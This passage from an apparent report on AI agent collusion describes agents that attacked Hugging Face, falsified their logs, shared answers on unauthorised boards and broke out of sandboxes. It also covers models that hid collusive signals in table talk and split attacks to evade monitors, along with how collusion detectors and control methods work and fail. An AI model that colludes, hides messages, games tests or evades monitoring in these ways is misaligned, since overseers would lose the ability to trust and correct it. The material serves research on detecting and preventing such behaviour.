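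Conformity on the wiki was weaker than in De Marzo's laboratory experiments, where the more capable models chose the majority option more often than its existing share, until everyone agreed. On the wiki, a majority style's share of new choices was about equal to its existing share or slightly lower, so the majority did not tend to grow. Each page kept the style its first writers happened to use.

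Part of the similarity may instead come from shared tasks and sources. Agents writing on the same page usually had the same task, and a statistics website that prints "1,234" with a comma could have led all its visitors to use one too. This explanation works less well for terms the agents had invented themselves, which they copied most closely.

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that anyone who writes first can steer such a population of agents without access to the models. The worry is reasonable, but they inferred it from old records and did not test it by planting messages. Agents may also be more careful about copying an answer or a procedure than a name.

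Copying also doesn't explain the most important fact, which is that agents started sharing answers at all, though it can explain why later agents joined in. An agent on its fourth question gained nothing by helping one on its second. It would probably never meet that agent again, and its name was disposable, so it had no punishment to fear and no reputation to build.

### The dispute over causes

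According to MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face attack calls it a "warning shot" and reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. The account also says that monitors reading the agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but weren't running during the tests. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were behind the attack. These facts suggest that the test was badly supervised and that many of its tasks were broken.

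Wijk and colleagues agree that impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, and that this led them to the board. But broken tasks can't fully explain such cooperation, because the questions on the wiki had answers that an agent could look up. Both groups did face limits, since the agents on the wiki had limited time and those in ExploitGym had a limited budget. *The Crowd in the Machine* emphasizes this pressure and compares the agents to people in a disaster, who improvise communication channels when no official one exists. The comparison describes the behaviour well, but people in a disaster usually need each other's help to survive, whereas each of these agents received its own score.

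Another explanation is that flawed training tasks teach models to cheat. MINT's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 environments that had loopholes. By the end, the model exploited loopholes in 40% of episodes. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, it broke out of its sandbox in 11% of runs. OpenAI has also said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so the July agents may have come from a model that had already been rewarded for using them. The Anthropic experiment is good evidence about agents' willingness to break out, but weaker evidence about why agents that had broken out would help one another.

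In a personal post that Platformer discusses, Cotra compares the attack with the known cases of cheating from six months earlier, in which single agents tampered with the tests of their own work. By that comparison, she writes, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company. Those agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them.

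Cotra's argument depends on whether the next change will be as large as the last one, and two points are not enough to establish a trend. "Halfway" is also hard to interpret without a scale. The agents wanted to pass a test, and there is no sign that they tried to keep running after it. When most of the active agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because of some outside process, the attack largely collapsed. Cotra accepts that the agents made little effort to hide from people, but argues that they easily could have, and that whether they did depended on what they happened to be trying to fool. The falsified logs support her, since the same technique would work against a human reader.

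Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, worries most about the communication itself. In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), he predicts that more capable agents will increasingly build their own communication channels, and that these could help them develop misaligned goals. The two incidents support the prediction about channels. The evidence on misaligned goals is mixed, because the goal on the board was still a passing score, but some agents gave up their own chance of one for the sake of the group.

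Repeating the July test with only solvable tasks, and then with models that had no training in collaboration, would show how much the broken tasks and the training each mattered. OpenAI told the investigators that even its own researchers no longer had access to the research model behind 95% of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol is available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents.

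## Detecting and preventing harmful coordination

### When reading the messages is not enough

Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because the agents had planned it in messages people could read. Reading messages works less well when agents hide what they mean or never discuss what they are doing.

Steganography is hiding information in ordinary-looking text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) studied it in a blackjack game where one player tracked the cards and used casual table talk to tell a partner how to bet. As with the marks in Lewis's signalling game, the words carried this meaning only for players who knew the code. Claude models judging the transcripts could not tell these games from honest ones without a few examples of the type of code in use. Given examples of a different kind of collusion,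 Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 dishonest games.

Colluding agents may also say nothing suspicious. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees in which some members had secret instructions to push through a particular option. In 57% of attempts, no colluding member argued for that option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman's best detector based on public positions caught only 5% of attempts when they limited false alarms to 1% of honest discussions.

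Results also depend on what a monitor searches for. Rose and colleagues ran the peer-review game with a Qwen3 model, and at least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 episodes. An AI judge found reasoning about collusion in only two of them. Searching for notes that loosen the rule, as Luo and colleagues did, might have revealed more.

### Reading activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Rose and colleagues built the benchmark NARCBench to test whether activations reveal collusion that isn't visible in the text. Its training scenarios are 50 committee decisions, in fields from medicine to cybersecurity, in which four agents discuss two options and vote. Each scenario runs once with all four agents honest and once with two of them told to collude and given a private channel.

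The researchers use these runs to train a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. This gives every agent a suspicion score. The detector can then combine the four scores by taking the highest one, or by subtracting the average of the lower two from the average of the upper two. With scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0, the subtraction gives 1.9. If all four agents score 2, perhaps because they are honestly discussing a fraud case, the subtraction gives 0, whereas the highest score alone would still look suspicious. No method was best on every task.

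Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen collusive run higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In committee scenarios from fields left out of training, the AUROC was 1.00 for all four models. In the blackjack game, the best method reached at least 0.99 for every model, although the probes were not trained on blackjack. Collusion was harder to detect in new kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review or slanting a news story. With Llama 3.1 70B, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This is a rough estimate because the test had only 36 honest runs.

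Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be too high when collusion is rare. If one run in 1,000 is collusive, then among 100,000 runs this detector would catch 38 of the 100 collusive ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common collusion is.

### Looking for what two agents share

Probes need labelled examples, which exist only for tactics that someone has anticipated. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) proposes a method that needs no labelled examples. It translates each agent's activations into a weighted list of words that the model is disposed to say, and looks for concepts that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group. For example, if agents A and B in a group of four share a concept at strength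 0.5, and each shares it with each of the other two at strength 0.1, the pair scores 0.4 for that concept. The highest-scoring pair determines the score of the whole run.

The table gives the average AUROC for four models.

| Detector | Committees | Blackjack | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes trained on labelled runs | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.729 |
| Comparison of pairs, no labels | 0.921 | 0.991 | 0.519 |

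Comparing pairs of agents did no better than chance on new kinds of task because the method assumes that honest agents have the same role. If one agent writes code and three review it, the reviewers share concepts for innocent reasons. The method also had only one observation per agent in these tasks. More observations helped in the committees, where its AUROC rose from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three.

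All the agents must also be copies of one model so that their activations are comparable. Nearly all the agents in the July attack met this condition, but 1,200 agents form about 720,000 pairs to compare. When hundreds of agents collude, the concepts they share no longer distinguish any one pair.

### Whether a detector finds a decision or an instruction

In NARCBench, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents were instructed to collude, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A NARCBench-style probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Their reconstruction of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

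They then trained a stronger probe with refusers among the honest training examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed. The timing of a test can also inflate results. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

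A detector of secret instructions would still be useful against an outsider who plants them. But in the peer-review game, where nobody told the agents to collude, the five NARCBench methods had AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.73, and three did no better than chance. Molinari and Bettineschi's method may also be detecting secret instructions rather than collusion, because a colluding pair in NARCBench shares a secret instruction as well as a plan. They could test this on pairs in which both agents received the instruction and refused to follow it.

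There is some evidence that activations also reflect the decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on their choices. The probe still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was removed. When used as a monitor with the instruction left in place, it caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In another test, they trained the collusive goal into the model's parameters instead of mentioning it in a prompt, and the probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995. They acknowledge that the probes may have detected other effects of that training.

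### Monitoring over many rounds

A long interaction gives a monitor more evidence but also more chances to raise a false alarm. If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each round, and the rounds are independent, it has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 100 rounds.

Rose and colleagues describe a statistical solution in which a monitor starts with a balance of 1. In each round, it multiplies the balance by the probability of the latest scores if the agents are colluding, divided by their probability if the agents are honest. It raises the alarm when the balance reaches 100. If the agents are honest, the expected balance stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the run. If the agents collude and the balance doubles in a typical round, the monitor raises the alarm after about seven rounds.

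They have not yet tested this on a large scale, and the guarantee requires an accurate model of how honest agents score. Mohsin and Rahman used a different method to limit false alarms, and its guarantee failed when the wording of the prompts changed.

Agents may also behave differently if they know about the monitor. Both papers cite experiments in which Aritra Das and colleagues told colluders that a probe was monitoring them. The probe ranked colluders above honest agents about as well as before, but it detected fewer colluders at a fixed threshold.

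All these detectors need every agent's activations. A company that runs its own models has them, but a customer renting a closed model usually doesn't, and neither did the volunteer who moderated the German wiki. If the agents come from different companies, the companies would have to share data or trust a third party with it. Checking each agent separately is not enough. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Makins and colleagues, who split an attack among several copies of a model and got past monitors that checked one copy at a time.

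### Training agents to insist on evidence

An operator who can't reliably detect collusion may be able to train agents not to collude in the first place. PROVE, a method from Luo and colleagues, rewards a verdict in the peer-review game according to the evidence behind it.

| What the reviewer received | Reward for accepting | Reward for rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, work correct | +1 | −1 |
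| Complete log, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better no matter how often the partner is right, so the reward doesn't need a penalty that grows with the agents' competence. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than a rejection without the log, so rejecting everything isn't the best strategy. During training, the agents still see the game's original points and feedback, and the new reward is used only to update their parameters.

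PROVE also rewards each step for its own result. A private note gets the same reward as the verdict that follows it, and an agent's work on its own task earns a reward if the answer is correct. After four training updates, a version without this second reward solved fewer tasks (80.8% versus 86.7%) and colluded more (25.0% versus 8.3%).

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each, then tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes. Collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0% (one of 100). The share of tasks solved went from 87.0% to 86.5%, with a 95% interval for the difference from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0. There is therefore no clear evidence of a loss, but a small one is possible. Collusion stayed between 0% and 1.7% when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

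The trained agents were told 164 times that a rejection was wrong, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents, which soon stopped rejecting. After such feedback, the trained agents wrote a note loosening the rule in 32% of cases, compared with 78% for the untrained agents. The trained agents then accepted without the log after 9% of these notes, compared with 72% for the untrained agents. In one note, a trained agent planned to request the log in pieces.

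A trained agent with an untrained partner accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. The untrained partner hardly changed its behaviour. Training only one agent therefore prevents most joint acceptances but leaves that agent's own work largely unchecked.

### The limits of PROVE

The 1.0% figure applies when messages were too short to carry the complete log. When messages were long enough, the trained agents still accepted without the log in 33% of their verdicts, down from 47.5%. Under the more lenient check that ignored formatting, the rate fell from 35% to 21%. Most reviewers in real deployments could presumably obtain the evidence, so these higher rates may be more relevant.

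Ten episodes is also a short test. A quarter of the trained agents accepted without the log at least once in those ten episodes. If the risk per episode stayed the same, about 94% would do so at least once in 100 episodes. Trained agents were less likely to repeat the behaviour, though. After an acceptance that earned points, they accepted again without the log in the next episode 44% of the time, compared with 98% for untrained agents.

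Luo and colleagues trained and tested PROVE in one game, with one rule and two agents at a time. The method needs a rule whose evidence a program can check, such as "approve code only after its tests pass". It doesn't directly apply to a rule like "accept only a fair summary", because deciding whether a summary is fair takes judgement.

### Changing payoffs and enforcing rules

Operators who can't retrain their agents may be able to change the payoffs from collusion, as contracts and mediators did in the repeated games. Luo and colleagues cite two papers that try to suppress collusion this way. Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) is about sellers. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards agents for reporting collusion and penalises the participants they identify.

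Rewards for reporting can turn collusion into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two colluders each get 10 points if both stay silent and 0 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 15 and its partner loses 20. Each agent then does better by reporting, whatever the other does. But two agents that care about their combined points, such as copies of a model with a shared score, will stay silent, because their total is 20 if both stay silent and −5 if one reports. If reporting alone earned 45 instead of 15, a single report would bring their total to 25, so they could gain by colluding just so that one of them could report it.

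The penalty needed to deter collusion depends on how well the operator can detect it. If a detector catches 38% of collusive runs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and colluding gains an agent 10 points, the penalty must exceed $10/(0.38-0.01)$, or about 27 points. An honest agent then loses an average of 0.27 points per run to false alarms. This calculation assumes that agents respond to expected payoffs, which many of Cahyono's agents did not.

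Forbidding collusion in the prompt seems to achieve little on its own. The agents in the peer-review game saw the rule in every episode. Rose and colleagues cite *Institutional AI* (Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) as finding that written prohibitions alone don't prevent collusion when agents are under pressure to optimise. *Institutional AI* studies simulated Cournot markets, in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. It proposes a "governance graph", a public document that lists the permitted states of the system, the sanctions for breaches and the ways to return to good standing. A program outside the agents applies the sanctions, so the agents have reason to believe the threat. The program still needs evidence of coordination, and sellers that collude tacitly may leave none except their prices and quantities.

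### Limiting memory

In the original peer-review study, Shi, Zhang and Yang found that limiting the interaction history reduced collusion. However, agents need memory for long jobs, and limiting it may not prevent other kinds of misbehaviour. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), cited by Luo and colleagues, Debeshee Das and colleagues find that misaligned goals can spread through persistent memory in ways that auditing or disabling the memory does not fix.

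The two findings are compatible. Deleting memory removes a lesson stored only there, but an agent can learn it again if the incentive remains, as Cahyono's DeepSeek agents quickly did. Agents may also keep information outside the memory that an operator controls, as they did on the German wiki. An operator who resets an agent's memory should therefore also remove the incentive and check which shared files and websites the agent can still read.

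### What deployers can do

The most direct precaution is to test agents in the combinations they will work in, and for as many episodes. A firm that uses five models has 15 possible pairs to test, counting pairs of the same model. Some failures in earlier experiments appeared only when different models met, and others only after several episodes or, in the simulated town, more than a week. A few clean runs are weak evidence of safety. Even if a pair colluded in a quarter of its runs, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing ten runs in a row without collusion.

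A good test would also include tasks that agents can't complete without breaking a rule, as in the July evaluation. Testers should replace a partner partway through some runs and record each agent's decisions separately. Otherwise, they could mistake one newcomer's refusal for the end of the problem.

Tests and monitors both need records that agents can't alter. In July, agents falsified entries in their own logs. Luo and colleagues recommend signed tool outputs or append-only logs. Each tool signs its outputs with a secret key that the agent doesn't have, so anyone can detect a changed copy. Agents can add entries to an append-only log but can't edit or delete old ones.

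If the reviewer could fetch the log directly from such a record, the message limit in the peer-review game would no longer matter. But a signature doesn't prove that the reviewer read the log, so operators would still need to plant faulty work occasionally and see whether reviewers reject it.

### Investigating what went wrong

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, METR called on AI companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal and notes that METR had already documented 44 incidents in its May 2026 report in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

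METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. It also wants them to find out whether agents deceived people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Under METR's proposal, investigators would also look for causes in training and assess whether the company's planned fixes would address them.

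A full investigation of an incident would require far more access than outsiders usually get. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could provide the basic facts sooner.

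The August investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt fell well short of this because it did not cover training. Even OpenAI's researchers have lost access to the model behind most of the agents, so nobody can now check whether a probe would have detected the plan. Companies could avoid such losses by preserving every model involved in a serious incident, along with its prompts and logs.

### Coordination without an agreement

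Competition law usually punishes coordination only when it involves an agreement. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts allow rivals to watch and follow each other's prices, even if all of them gain, as long as each decides for itself. EU law also bans "concerted practices" that fall short of a formal agreement, but it too lets a firm adapt independently to its competitors.

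The pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations never communicated, so firms using such programs would probably be acting lawfully even if they charged nearly monopoly prices. The emails that vending-machine agents exchanged about minimum prices, however, would look like a price-fixing agreement if employees had sent them. It is less clear whether two firms have agreed to anything when their programs exchange such messages without anyone at either firm knowing.

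Shared pricing software falls between these cases. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by licensing the same pricing software. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, in 2024 over its use of landlords' confidential data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software would stop using competitors' non-public data to calculate rents, but RealPage could still train its models on such data once it was at least 12 months old. Cao and Hu's model suggests that these limits may not be enough to prevent coordination, because sellers that use the same pricing model can receive matching recommendations even if the data are old.

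Two states have passed broader rules. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further. It treats landlords as having made an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents using software that coordinates between owners.

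Neither law would apply to two petrol stations whose separate programs had learned to keep prices high by reacting to each other. Legislators could ban high prices that result from such learning, but courts would then have to distinguish them from high prices caused by costs or demand. That is difficult, because even the detailed price records in the German petrol-station study were not enough to establish why margins rose.
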